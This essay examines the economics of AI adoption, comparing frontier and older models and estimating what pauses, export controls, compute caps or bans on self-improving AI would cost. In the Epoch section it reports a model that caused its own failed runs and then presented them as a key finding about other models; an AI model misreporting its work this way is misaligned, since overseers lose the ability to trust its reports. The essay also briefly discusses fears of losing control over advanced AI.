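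Models that scored 0.10 higher on the index tended to cost about 50% more. Open-weight models were roughly 90% cheaper than closed models with the same score. Closed models still handled most of the tokens on OpenRouter throughout 2025, and about three quarters of them in December, so buyers were not choosing on score and price alone.

Buyers must therefore value something else about closed models, such as abilities that the tests miss, faster answers, customer support or a company they trust with their data. Some may not have got round to switching. In Vercel's later figures, open-weight models handled 56% of tokens by August 2026, which suggests that habit and doubts about quality explained at least part of the gap.

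Most buyers also chose models well below the best available. In December 2025 the top model scored above 0.70, but 90% of tokens went to models scoring about 0.6 or less. The average score varied by type of work:

| Use | Average score of the models used |
|---|---|
| Programming | 0.51 |
| Science | 0.47 |
| Trivia | 0.37 |
| Translation | 0.32 |

Translation ranks last, although larger models had clearly helped Merali's translators a year earlier. The most likely reason is that cheap models had since become good enough for translation. If so, frontier access mattered for that work for only a year or two, which supports the view that restricting access delays gains rather than eliminating them.

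Token counts also understate how much buyers value the best models. If a firm sends 10% of its tokens to a model that costs $8 per million and the rest to one that costs $0.50, the expensive model accounts for 64% of the bill.

Buyers also moved to better models as soon as they could. The median score of the models in use, weighted by tokens, rose from 0.30 in January 2025 to 0.44 in December. None of the ten most popular models in December existed in February. In the 2026 journal version of the study, Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis argue that firms are using lower prices to buy better AI as well as cheaper AI. asator quotes the passage in *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, a German newsletter post.

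The pattern doesn't prove that firms gained much from upgrading. Companies such as Anthropic usually launch a new version at the old version's price per token, so a firm may switch just because it believes the new model is no worse. Paying several times as much for the best model is stronger evidence that a firm expects to gain from it, but in 2025 few firms did so for most of their work.

Price cuts alone don't seem to increase use much either. Demirer and colleagues estimated that a 10% price cut raises the number of tokens sold by slightly more than 10%, so total spending hardly changes. They compared companies selling the same model at different prices, so some of the extra sales probably came from competitors. The whole market's short-run response is likely smaller. This fits the survey in which only 18% of non-investing firms blamed the cost of AI.

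Cost is a bigger problem for firms that use AI heavily, so they have the strongest reason to ask whether a cheaper model would be good enough. After a period when staff at technology companies used AI almost without limit, many businesses discovered how expensive paying by the token can be, according to Michigan Public's *AI tokens could become the kilowatt-hour of the AI age* (2026).

OpenRouter's data are limited because its customers are mostly young companies building apps, and nearly half of its recent traffic was programming. The data leave out monthly subscriptions, which many ordinary firms use. They also end in 2025, before agents could do a day's work unattended, so demand for the best models may have grown since.

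Buyers chose the most capable models for programming, but Hua found that better models made no measurable difference there. Perhaps programmers are paying for benchmark scores that don't help them. They may also be paying for time saved, fewer corrections or the occasional hard problem solved, none of which the merge rate measures. A company could find out by randomly assigning its programmers an older or a newer model for several months, recording their hours and having colleagues review the code without knowing which model wrote it.

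## Gains that may depend on the newest models

Computers, chatbots and the new cutting die were of little use until people learned to work with them, and firms that were slow to learn gained little. The strongest case for newer models is that this may change. If an AI agent could pick up a firm's work as a new employee does, even a badly run firm could use one without first learning how, and the slow spread of earlier technologies would be a poor guide to how fast AI will spread. Better models may also make new kinds of work possible, speed up research, or help new firms replace those that are slow to adopt AI.

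### Hiring an AI instead of adopting one

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, argues that AI has had little effect on the economy because models still lack important abilities. He dismisses the common explanation that technologies take a long time to spread as "cope", or an excuse. Borrowing a comparison from the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, he notes that skilled, enterprising immigrants find useful work in a new country almost at once, without anyone first reorganising the economy for them. Patel argues that an AI with the same abilities should fit in even faster because it could read all of a firm's messages and files in minutes. Hiring people is risky because bad candidates are hard to spot, but once one copy of an AI had proved itself, the firm could order more.

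Patel thinks the main ability AI models lack is learning on the job. He describes a dinner where a biologist said her work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model to do that. But training a model on how one laboratory prepares its slides, and then again for that laboratory's next small task, would not be worthwhile. A person learns such things after a few corrections.

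His evidence that models lack this ability is how little firms pay for them. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so firms would spend trillions on AI that could match them. In late 2025 he put AI companies' revenue at about a ten-thousandth of the wage bill. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, points out that revenue is an imperfect measure because competition from open-weight models pushes prices below what the work is worth. Todd also calculates that the revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. At 8-fold a year, even a 10,000-fold gap would close in about four and a half years, though nobody knows whether that growth can continue.

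Patel put his argument to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in an early 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Amodei agreed that models were not yet at human level, but said that even a product that works takes time to spread. His example was Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which is very easy to set up but which start-ups still adopt many months before a large food company does. The large company's lawyers and security staff have to approve it, its leaders have to justify spending perhaps $50 million, and someone has to plan the rollout to thousands of developers. Amodei calls this diffusion "fast, but not infinitely fast". Anthropic's revenue went from about $100 million in 2023 to $1 billion in 2024 and $9–10 billion in 2025.

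Amodei's company sells the tool, so he has a reason to blame the delay on customers' paperwork instead of the model. But he also plans Anthropic's spending as if the delay were real. Data centres take a year or two to build, so Anthropic has to guess its sales that far ahead. Amodei expects AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a data center" within about one to three years, but thinks trillions of dollars in revenue might take another year or two to follow, or conceivably five. He said Anthropic would go bankrupt if it bought enough computing power for tenfold annual growth and got fivefold growth instead.

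Missing capability can't be the whole explanation, because people with access to the same models use them very differently. American workers use AI much more than Europeans do, and start-ups in the INSEAD trial found more uses for it after a few hours of seeing examples. Patel could reply that today's models are tools that need a skilled user, while an AI worker would not. But laggard firms have always been able to hire people who learn on the job, and they still lag. Good recruits can't do much for a firm that gives them the wrong work or ignores their suggestions. An AI worker would help such a firm most if it also took over some of the managing, which the owner would have to allow.

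### How close agents are to doing a job

Epoch AI tested six leading models on tasks its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). It graded the results by the standards it expects of employees. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average.

A score of 65% doesn't mean a model saves 65% of the work, because someone still has to find and fix its mistakes, some of which are easy to miss. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. Models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that needed judgement.

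Epoch's staff already partly automate basic chart-making. They dropped it from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. As in the earlier drafting example, use jumped once the model was reliable enough.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in the November round met the employee standard on any task. But Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks. If the two rounds were comparable, Anthropic's best model improved by 17 points in a few weeks.

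Epoch's results are good evidence for Patel's view because its staff study AI for a living, so weak adoption capacity is unlikely to explain the models' failures. But Epoch is one small research organisation, and much of its work is more open-ended than an insurance broker's. Other users see similar unevenness. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) defines artificial general intelligence as AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, and calls Fable 5.2 "almost" there. His definition leaves out most actual jobs, where computer use is only one of the tasks.

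Agents are also getting better at operating ordinary software. Amodei named their limited ability to do this as one of the things holding back their use. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of this skill, and took about 40 minutes a task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. If an agent can use a firm's existing programs through the screen, the firm doesn't have to pay to connect them, which is one of the complementary investments that laggards put off.

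### Work that older models could not do

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on paid freelance projects, such as architectural drawings, videos and web apps, and human judges compare the results with a professional's. When the index began, the best agent matched the professional on 2.5% of projects. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Opus 4.8 has since reached 8.3% and Fable 5 15.8%. Better software around the models accounts for part of the rise from 2.5%.

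Fable 5 succeeded on freelance projects almost twice as often as Opus 4.8, although Hua found no clear difference between the two models in everyday coding. This may be because freelance projects are harder than the work developers usually delegate. Even Fable 5 failed on five projects out of six, so a client would still have to check everything.

Newer models also made very large software projects affordable. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026) describes how one engineer supervising Claude translated Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from about 535,000 lines of code in one programming language into another in 11 days. GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot coding agent as more than 800,000 lines in about three and a half months, with one engineer, backed by a team, doing most of the work. According to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (November 2026), in the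 newsletter Engineer's Codex, that engineer put the AI bill at about $120,000 and estimated that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

Suppose the old way needed five engineers for 18 months at $200,000 a year each, or $1.5 million. One engineer for three and a half months costs about $58,000, and the AI bill brings the total to just under $180,000. Many firms that would never spend $1.5 million to replace old software might spend $180,000. Old software also limits what firms gain from AI, as it seemed to at the company that set out to double its output, so a firm that used a model to replace its old code cheaply would also be making a complementary investment in AI.

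Both rewrites were unusually easy to check, because the old program showed exactly what the new one should do. An insurance broker reorganising its client files has nothing similar to compare the result with. Both firms also had expert engineers. Neither account compares the newest model with the one before it, so it is unclear what a firm using a slightly older model would have missed.

In mathematics, better models have produced proofs that better management would not have got out of the models of 2024. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), by the LessWrong writer djbinder, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, more than in the years from 1992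 to 2025 combined.

The mathematics results are weaker evidence about the economy. A computer can check every step of a proof, so a model can get immediate feedback on whether it is right, which is not possible with a new drug or a marketing plan. People still have to understand the results before they can build on them. OpenAI's AI has proved a result in Yang-Mills theory, which is part of the mathematics behind particle physics. Linford (2026) reported in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* that by mid-November, physicists appointed by OpenAI had affirmed the computer-checked version, but that the company had not released the 1,147-page written proof.

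In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) does not expect the newest model to be noticeably better than Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for most purposes, but recommends it for difficult, complex or long tasks. Kan and colleagues take a similar view, and they deliberately left government and real estate out of their benchmark.

### Research and the growth rate

The hope that AI will bring a lasting rise in growth rests mostly on research. The standard account is *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. In their model, growth comes from new ideas. Ideas may get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and research effort then has to keep growing just to hold growth steady. A simplified version is:

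growth in ideas = [(1 − m) × growth in researchers + m × growth in machine capacity] ÷ d

Here m is the share of research tasks that machines do, and d measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Suppose the number of researchers grows 3% a year and d is 3. Without machines, the stock of ideas grows 1% a year. If machines do a third of the tasks and machine capacity grows 12% a year, total research effort grows 6% a year and the stock of ideas grows 2%. The faster growth lasts as long as machine capacity keeps growing at that rate, whereas a single jump in capacity would raise growth only temporarily.

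Faster growth also funds more machines, which adds to the effect. If machines did all the research, and ideas did not get harder to find too quickly, growth could keep accelerating. The newest models matter because a more capable model can do more of the tasks, which raises m. Machine capacity can grow without them, since a laboratory can run last year's model on more chips.

The formula assumes that machine work can substitute for human work. If it can't, the slowest research tasks eventually limit how fast research can go, which is the weak-links problem again. Amodei accepts part of this objection. He told Patel that after an AI finds a cure, companies still have to manufacture it and regulators have to approve it. He said Covid vaccines took about a year and a half to reach everyone, and that polio still exists decades after the first vaccine.

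AI may already be speeding up AI research. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

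That estimate depends a lot on the method:

| Method | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's version of Epoch's capability index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including other developers' models | 1.4 times |

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before, it would be about 1.2 times as fast without AI, so AI would have sped it up by about 60%. Early in the year, Amodei had put the speed-up from coding models at 15–20%, compared with about 5% six months earlier. Outsiders can't properly check METR's estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers.

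Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration of AI research over the next year. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a "naive extrapolation" leads to superintelligence within a year. But bottlenecks could still appear. METR's Thomas Kwa points out that if research needs coding and other work in fixed proportion, faster coding can raise output only up to a limit. If coding takes half of researchers' time, output can at most double, even if coding becomes instant.

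The estimate is also about AI research, not economic growth. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Fable 5.2, a product of this faster research, still failed on Epoch's tasks.

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue in their 2025 essay *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* that research has contributed only a modest part of economic growth. They add that researchers also handle equipment, run projects and work with other people, so an AI that could replace them could do most other jobs too, and most of its value would come from those jobs. In their view, capability still matters because broad automation needs better models than today's. But the gains would have to come through ordinary firms, including those that are slow to adopt new technology.

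### New firms instead of reformed ones

Firms that are slow to adopt AI need not learn to use it if better firms replace them. *AI-Native Firms* (Kim and Koning, 2026) compares start-ups that have made AI central to how they work or what they sell with other start-ups from the same industry and years. The data covered nearly 2,900 companies from the start-up programme Y Combinator and tens of thousands of other venture-backed firms, according to HCAMag's *Will AI-native firms require fewer workers?*.

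The AI-native firms had 25% fewer staff but similar valuations, so investors valued them at about a third more per employee. Their share of engineers was 13% higher, and their shares of managers and entry-level workers were each about 15% lower. Kim and Koning conclude that building AI into the product, more than giving staff AI tools, is a primary way these firms grow without large teams. A new insurance broker of this kind might have a model draft every quote and employ a few people to handle the exceptions, so it would have no idle drafters to move to other jobs.

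Valuations reflect investors' hopes, and investors were keen on AI, so a higher valuation per employee doesn't prove higher output per employee. The founders may also have been more talented to begin with. The Next Web's *AI-native startups hire fewer juniors and more elites, Harvard study finds* reports that these firms' hires skew towards senior, elite-educated people in Silicon Valley, and there are too few of them to staff the whole economy.

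The firms in the study were also founded between 2020 and 2024, so they started with much weaker models than today's. This suggests that organising a firm around AI from the start matters more than having the newest model, although these firms can switch to each new model as it comes out.

AI has made it easier to start a business, but not necessarily to succeed with one. In *Generative AI Expands Solo Entrepreneurial Entry, Yet Team Advantage Persists*, Kim and Kang analysed more than 160,000 launches on Product Hunt, a site where people present new products. Launches rose sharply after ChatGPT came out, mostly because of people working alone, but teams still dominated the top rankings.

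Replacing laggards would also take a long time. They employ a large share of workers, and in the United States productive firms have become less likely to displace them. A new broker or accountancy firm may need a licence, and customers may be slow to leave the firm they know. If new firms took 3% of the laggards' remaining business every year, the laggards would still have about three quarters of it after ten years.

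## What restricting frontier models would cost

If some of the gains from AI depend on the newest models, limiting those models has a cost, which depends partly on the kind of limit. Staged release, vetted access and export controls restrict who may use a model that already exists, while caps on computing power, training pauses and bans on self-improving AI slow the building of new ones.

### Six kinds of limit

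| Measure | What it limits | What firms can still use |
|---|---|---|
| Staged release | When the public gets a new model | The previous model, for some weeks or months |
| Vetted access | Which organisations get a model | A version with more safeguards, or a weaker model |
| Export controls | Which countries or nationalities get a model | Older models, and models from other countries |
| Compute cap | How much computing power goes into one model or one data centre | Existing models, if the cap leaves enough power to run them |
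| Training pause | The building of any more capable model | All existing models, and new software around them |
| Ban on self-improving AI | The use of AI to build better AI | Existing models, and new ones that people develop more slowly |

The United States has already seen several restrictions on access to frontier models. Anthropic first gave its Mythos model to roughly 50 organisations in April 2026 and announced in June that it would extend access to about 200, according to a briefing on Mondaq, a legal news site. According to *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026), several accounts describe the June directive that took Claude Fable 5 off the market as the first export control aimed at specific AI models instead of chips.

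A slowdown is still only a proposal. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes something milder than a pause, in which companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. Anthropic has committed to giving such evaluators access similar to an employee's. Limits on the pace of progress would need agreement among companies, and later among governments. Amodei's first concern is that AI has been advancing much faster since the summer because it increasingly helps build its successors.

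A ban on self-improving AI would target only the use of AI to build better AI. Engineers at AI companies use coding models every day, so lawmakers would have to decide how much of that help to prohibit.

### The American framework for early access

The closest thing the United States has to a standing restriction comes from an executive order of 2 June 2026. According to the law firm Taft's summary, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, federal agencies use a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers who volunteer give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners, which they and the government choose together. The order rules out mandatory licensing.

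Trump pulled an earlier version of the executive order because of worries that it could make the United States less competitive in AI, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. That version reportedly asked for 90 days of access, and TechTarget warned that even 30 days could delay releases and purchases of AI services. Companies that rely on frontier models without building them may get new capabilities later, according to Hayes, Jolson and colleagues in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*. Ordinary customers could also wait longer than 30 days, because trusted partners have their own access period after the government's.

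The system may be stricter in practice than the order. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the system de facto licensing. The administration had not published the framework by October, so businesses could not tell which models it covered.

### Who says that slowing AI costs growth

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's AI adviser until March 2026, wrote in May that "stopping progress in AI would be equivalent to halting the U.S. economy". As evidence, he said AI had supplied 75% of GDP growth in the first quarter. Bove (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar says the quiet part out loud*, shows how such a figure can be calculated. Investment in computers and other information equipment, software, and research and development accounted for 1.52 percentage points of the 2% growth. But those categories include much spending unrelated to AI.

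The American Edge Project, a pro-technology advocacy group, estimated in December 2025 that planned and unfinished data centres would create almost 700,000 permanent jobs and 4.7 million temporary ones. Bove contrasts this estimate with Brookings research, which found that the local benefits of a typical large data centre shrink substantially once construction ends.

Trump's own argument against a slowdown is mainly about rivalry. In September, Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk asked the industry to slow down. Two days later, Trump told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) describes an administration that sees AI as a contest with China and light regulation as the way to stay ahead. Someone could accept that argument and still think a slowdown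 would reduce growth only slightly.

Amodei wants to slow AI development, though he expects more from AI than most of his opponents do. He believes it could cure most major diseases within five to ten years and greatly speed up economic growth. If he is right, each year of delay would postpone large benefits, and he accepts that because he thinks the danger of moving faster is worse.

### Spending on AI is not the same as gains from AI

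Sacks's figure measures spending on AI, mostly on data centres and the equipment in them. It doesn't measure the extra output firms get from using the models. A restriction could reduce either, and the two losses need separate estimates.

Data centre spending has added less to US GDP than it seems, because much of the equipment is imported. If an American company buys $100 of servers from Taiwan, the national accounts add $100 of investment and subtract $100 of imports, so GDP doesn't change. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy to estimate what would have happened without the boom. By the third quarter of 2026, data centre spending was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, but imported equipment made up about 1 percentage point of that. The building boom had raised GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the effect of the rise in share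 prices that came with it.

If both reversed, Furman estimates that growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second, "nothing resembling a recession". The estimate comes from one model and leaves out any productivity gains from AI.

The other mistake in the subtraction is to assume that everything else would stay the same. Yglesias (2026) points out in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* that the investors, builders and electricity now tied up in AI would not sit idle. Furman had made a similar point a year earlier about an even larger figure. Information equipment and software accounted for 92% of US growth in the first half of 2025 (Fortune, 2025), but he thought that without the boom, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower and other industries would have grown more.

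His 2026 data fit that view. Private investment excluding computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. Spending on non-residential construction other than data centres and power fell 13% in a year. AI probably didn't cause all of these declines, but some of the money would likely return if data centre construction slowed.

The forecasting firm Capital Economics reached a similar estimate, that an AI investment pullback would reduce US growth by about 0.3 percentage points, according to EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession*. The firm expected builders to finish projects already under way as long as demand for AI services kept growing. A restriction that also reduced that demand would do more damage.

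The national figures offer little support for Sacks on the gains from using AI. US output per hour grew 1.3% a year from 2013 to 2019 and has grown 2.4% a year since 2022, and optimists credit AI for part of the increase. *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, tested six measures of how exposed each industry is to AI, and none predicted where productivity sped up through 2024. Working hours fell most in industries that had kept more staff than they needed during the pandemic, so much of the improvement may be a one-time correction.

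The industry data are good evidence against the claim that AI already props up the economy. But they end in 2024, before most of the models that a restriction would now affect were released, so they are weak evidence about what a freeze in 2027 would cost.

### A one-year freeze

The output lost to a freeze on new models depends on adoption. Suppose existing models could raise output by 6% if every firm used them well, but firms currently get a quarter of that, or 1.5%. Suppose also that new models raise the potential gain by a fifth each year.

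Without a freeze, the potential gain rises to 7.2% next year. With one, it stays at 6%. If adoption remains at 25%, the freeze costs a quarter of the 1.2-point difference:

1.2% × 0.25 = 0.3% of output

For the United States, that is about $100 billion.

What happens after the freeze matters far more. The table assumes that adoption rises steadily from 25% in the first year to 75% in the tenth. In the middle two columns, development resumes but models remain a year behind where they would have been. The potential gain grows by a fifth every year in one of these columns and by a fixed 1.2 points a year in the other. In the last column, developers catch up completely within a year.

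| Year | Adoption | Loss, potential grows by a fifth a year | Loss, potential rises 1.2 points a year | Loss if models catch up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 4 | 42% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0 |
| 7 | 58% | 2.1% | 0.7% | 0 |
| 10 | 75% | 4.6% | 0.9% | 0 |
| Ten years added up, as a share of one year's output | | 18% | 6% | 0.3% |

Slow adoption therefore postpones the loss from a lasting delay but doesn't remove it. Firms would hardly notice the freeze in its first year, because most of them aren't using the models they have. By the tenth year, many would be using AI well, but their models would be a year older than they would have been without the freeze. If adoption were still 25% by then, the compounded loss would be 1.5% instead of 4.6%, but the economy would also have gained far less from AI.

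Developers are more likely to catch up after a freeze if they can keep buying chips and doing research during it, because they could then train a much larger model as soon as it ended. They are less likely to catch up if AI does much of the research, because they would not have the new models that would have helped. METR found that AI is already speeding up Anthropic's work, which makes a full recovery less plausible than it would have been a few years ago.

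The growth rate of 20% a year is a guess. Merali's forecast, recalculated with cost savings, implies only about 7% a year, which would cut the freeze's first-year cost to 0.1%. That figure leaves out any new tasks that better models could do. AI Frontiers found that published forecasts of AI's effect on the economy range from modest gains to explosive growth. The cost of a freeze varies just as widely, depending on the forecast.

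The same example gives rough figures for the other measures:

- **A 30-day wait for each new model** costs about a twelfth as much as the freeze in the first year, or 0.025% of output. That is about $8 billion in the United States.
- **Losing closed models but keeping open-weight ones** costs about 0.1%, if the open-weight models trail by four months and the frontier keeps moving.
- **A ban on self-improving AI** costs about 0.11% in the first year, if AI has been speeding up progress by 60%, as METR's figures for Anthropic imply. The potential gain would then grow 12.5% a year instead of 20%.

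A permanent ban on self-improving AI would be narrower than the one-year freeze but would cost almost three times as much, about 13% of output by the tenth year, because the loss would grow every year. That figure is based on using one company's benchmark progress as a measure of the whole economy's potential, and a ban that still allowed coding assistants would cost less.

### Lost investment and lower share prices

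The example counts only what firms produce with AI, but a pause would also hurt the companies that build it. In *Financing the AI Buildout*, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) estimates that planned American data centres would need about $10.3 trillion of investment between 2025 and 2032, or 3.6% of GDP a year. Five big technology companies will probably spend more than $800 billion in 2026, exceeding their combined operating cash flow for the first time. They increasingly rely on leases and borrowed money, so lenders and property investors would share the losses if a pause made data centres less valuable.

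Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, estimated the effect on shares in May 2026. He imagined an international agency enforcing a two-year pause from the start of 2028. It would restrict all data centres above a size roughly matching the best AI released in 2026, slow progress in AI to a fifth of its normal speed and cut spending on training by 90%. His median estimate was that the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, would fall 27.8% at once:

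| Group of companies | Value before the pause | Immediate change | Change after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model developers | $3 trillion | −69% | −64% |
| Chip companies | $8 trillion | −56% | −50% |
| AI applications | $4 trillion | −44% | −34% |
| Large cloud companies | $22 trillion | −34% | −24% |
| The rest of the index | $35 trillion | −12% | −1% |
| Total | $72 trillion | −28% | −18% |

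The length of the pause hardly affects the result. The index falls 27.5% with a one-year pause and 29.6% with a four-year pause. The strictness of regulation afterwards matters a little more. McCluskey's median case assumes that AI progresses at half its unrestricted pace once the pause ends. The index falls 24.5% if AI progresses at 75% of that unrestricted pace and 30.3% if it progresses at 30%. The result depends most on how central AI is to economic growth and how much of AI's value depends on new training runs. The index falls 18.9% with both set low and 35.9% with both set high.

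In the worked example, if the potential gain grew 10% a year after the freeze instead of 20%, the loss in year ten would be 17% of output instead of 4.6%.

McCluskey's estimate also assumes that, without a pause, investors in 2028 would expect AI revenue to reach $200 trillion by 2040, about six times the size of today's US economy. He calls some of his assumptions fairly arbitrary. One of them is that share prices before the pause would not be a bubble. If they were, part of the fall would have happened anyway. The program's raw figure for lost AI value is $840 trillion, almost twelve times the value of the whole index, so the published percentages must depend heavily on later adjustments.

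A more basic objection is that share prices measure expected profits rather than output. Money that leaves AI companies mostly goes into other assets, and workers and equipment eventually move to other uses too. McCluskey's own figures include some of this shift, since companies outside AI recover nearly all their losses within a year. He also expects interest rates in 2029 of about 7% with a pause and 11% without any AI regulation, so other borrowers would benefit from a pause.

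Falling share prices would still hurt the economy for a while, because people who feel poorer spend less. If households cut their spending by three cents for each dollar they lose, the $12.7 trillion shortfall that McCluskey expects after a year would reduce spending by about $380 billion, or 1.1% of GDP. The true effect would probably be smaller, because foreigners own some of the shares and the Federal Reserve could cut interest rates. It could still exceed the 0.3% that the worked example gives for the first year.

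### Prices, and the power to run models

A pause could also slow the fall in the price of AI, because much of that fall comes from new models that do the same work with less computing. Suppose a broker wants a model to read every email from its clients, which costs $1 per client per day. If prices kept falling 13-fold a year, as they have recently, the same work would cost 8 cents a year later. If developers could not train new models, and better chips and software only halved the price, it would cost 50 cents, and the broker might decide not to use the model.

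The cost would depend on the details of the rule. A cap on only the largest training runs would still let developers build small, cheap models, but they could no longer train those models on the answers of ever stronger ones. McCluskey also expects a pause to make AI cheaper to run for a time by freeing computers previously used for training.

A cap that covered whole data centres could do the opposite, since the same chips can train new models and run old ones. In the worked example, if a shortage of computing power stopped firms from raising adoption from 25% to 30%, they would lose 5% of a potential gain of 6%, or 0.3% of output. The freeze costs as much in its first year, and a government could impose the cap and the freeze together. McCluskey assumes that a pause would slow other high-performance computing by 15%, because regulators could not perfectly separate it from the research they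 meant to stop.

The strongest economic argument against compute caps is that they may slow firms' adoption of AI as well as the development of more capable models. A rule that limited training but let firms run existing models would avoid much of the harm to adoption, if regulators could enforce the distinction.

### Which firms would bear the cost

Behind this average, losses would vary widely between firms. In the first year of the freeze, a firm that used AI well on every suitable task would lose 1.2% of its output. A firm with 5% adoption, like the broker that sent everyone a login and a link to a help page, would lose 0.06%. Leading firms would lose the most at first, and laggards' losses would grow later if they caught up.

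How much a firm would lose from restrictions also depends on the kind of work it does. Hua found that programmers who lost Fable 5 for 19 days did about as well on everyday coding with the next-best model. A company that designs chips or rewrites very old software would lose more, because the newest models may make some of its projects possible for the first time. Start-ups that build models into their products would also lose more than firms that use them to write emails.

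Vetted access would probably favour large organisations, which have lawyers and security staff to handle an application. A small software company could then be barred from using a better model that its biggest competitor has. Export controls are meant to cut off foreign customers, but the June directive also cut off American ones.

Some of the largest losses would fall on companies that make AI or supply its equipment. Capital Economics expects Taiwan and South Korea to suffer more than the United States from a pullback in investment. American construction workers would lose jobs building data centres, though some could work on the factories, offices and warehouses that builders have been neglecting.

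## Whether slow adoption supports a safety-motivated slowdown

Many people who want to slow AI development fear that humans could lose control of systems far more capable than today's, and that this could end in human extinction. Slow adoption seems to give them an economic argument as well:

1. Over the next few years, firms can gain more by learning to use existing models than by getting better ones.
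2. A slowdown leaves existing models on the market, so most of those gains still arrive.
3. Researchers can use the extra time to make advanced AI safer.
4. A slowdown therefore buys safety cheaply.

In the worked example, a one-year freeze lowers output by only 0.3% in its first year, which initially supports the case for a safety-motivated slowdown. But if models stay a year behind and keep improving at a compound rate, the yearly loss reaches 4.6% by the tenth year. The argument from slow adoption is therefore strongest for the next few years. These estimates also leave out lost lives.

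### Pausing only self-improvement

The AI researcher Beren Millidge made the boldest version of this argument in September 2026. He would stop companies from using AI to build better AI, whether through AI research, chip design or AI-related coding. Everyone else could still use AI to write ordinary software, prove theorems or study proteins.

Millidge argues that a pause on automating AI research could speed up other sciences for a while. A model's abilities depend heavily on its training data, and AI companies now spend heavily on data for automating their own research. If a rule stopped them, they could spend that money on data for biology or materials instead. He also expects that in an unrestricted race, AI companies would outbid everyone else for computing power, so ordinary users would lose out even without a pause. He accepts that in the long run, a pause would leave both AI and other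 fields behind where they would otherwise have been.

The money might not move as Millidge hopes. Peter McCluskey estimated that frontier developers' shares would lose more than two thirds of their value in a pause, and such companies may cut research instead of redirecting it. Millidge also guesses that a model trained only for biology could be 10 to 100 times more capable at biology than a general model with the same budget. He offers no measurements, and mathematics is a counterexample, since Levent Alpöge found his proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, a general-purpose model. The community behind Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

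Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, makes a more cautious case in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (March 2026). He doubts that narrower AI could supply as many of the benefits as its advocates hope. He argues for what he calls capability restraint because, if making the next generation of AI safe takes longer than the race allows and nobody slows down, people will build it before it is safe. This argument doesn't depend on slow adoption. He thinks a wise and well-coordinated world would take at least a few extra years to reach superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

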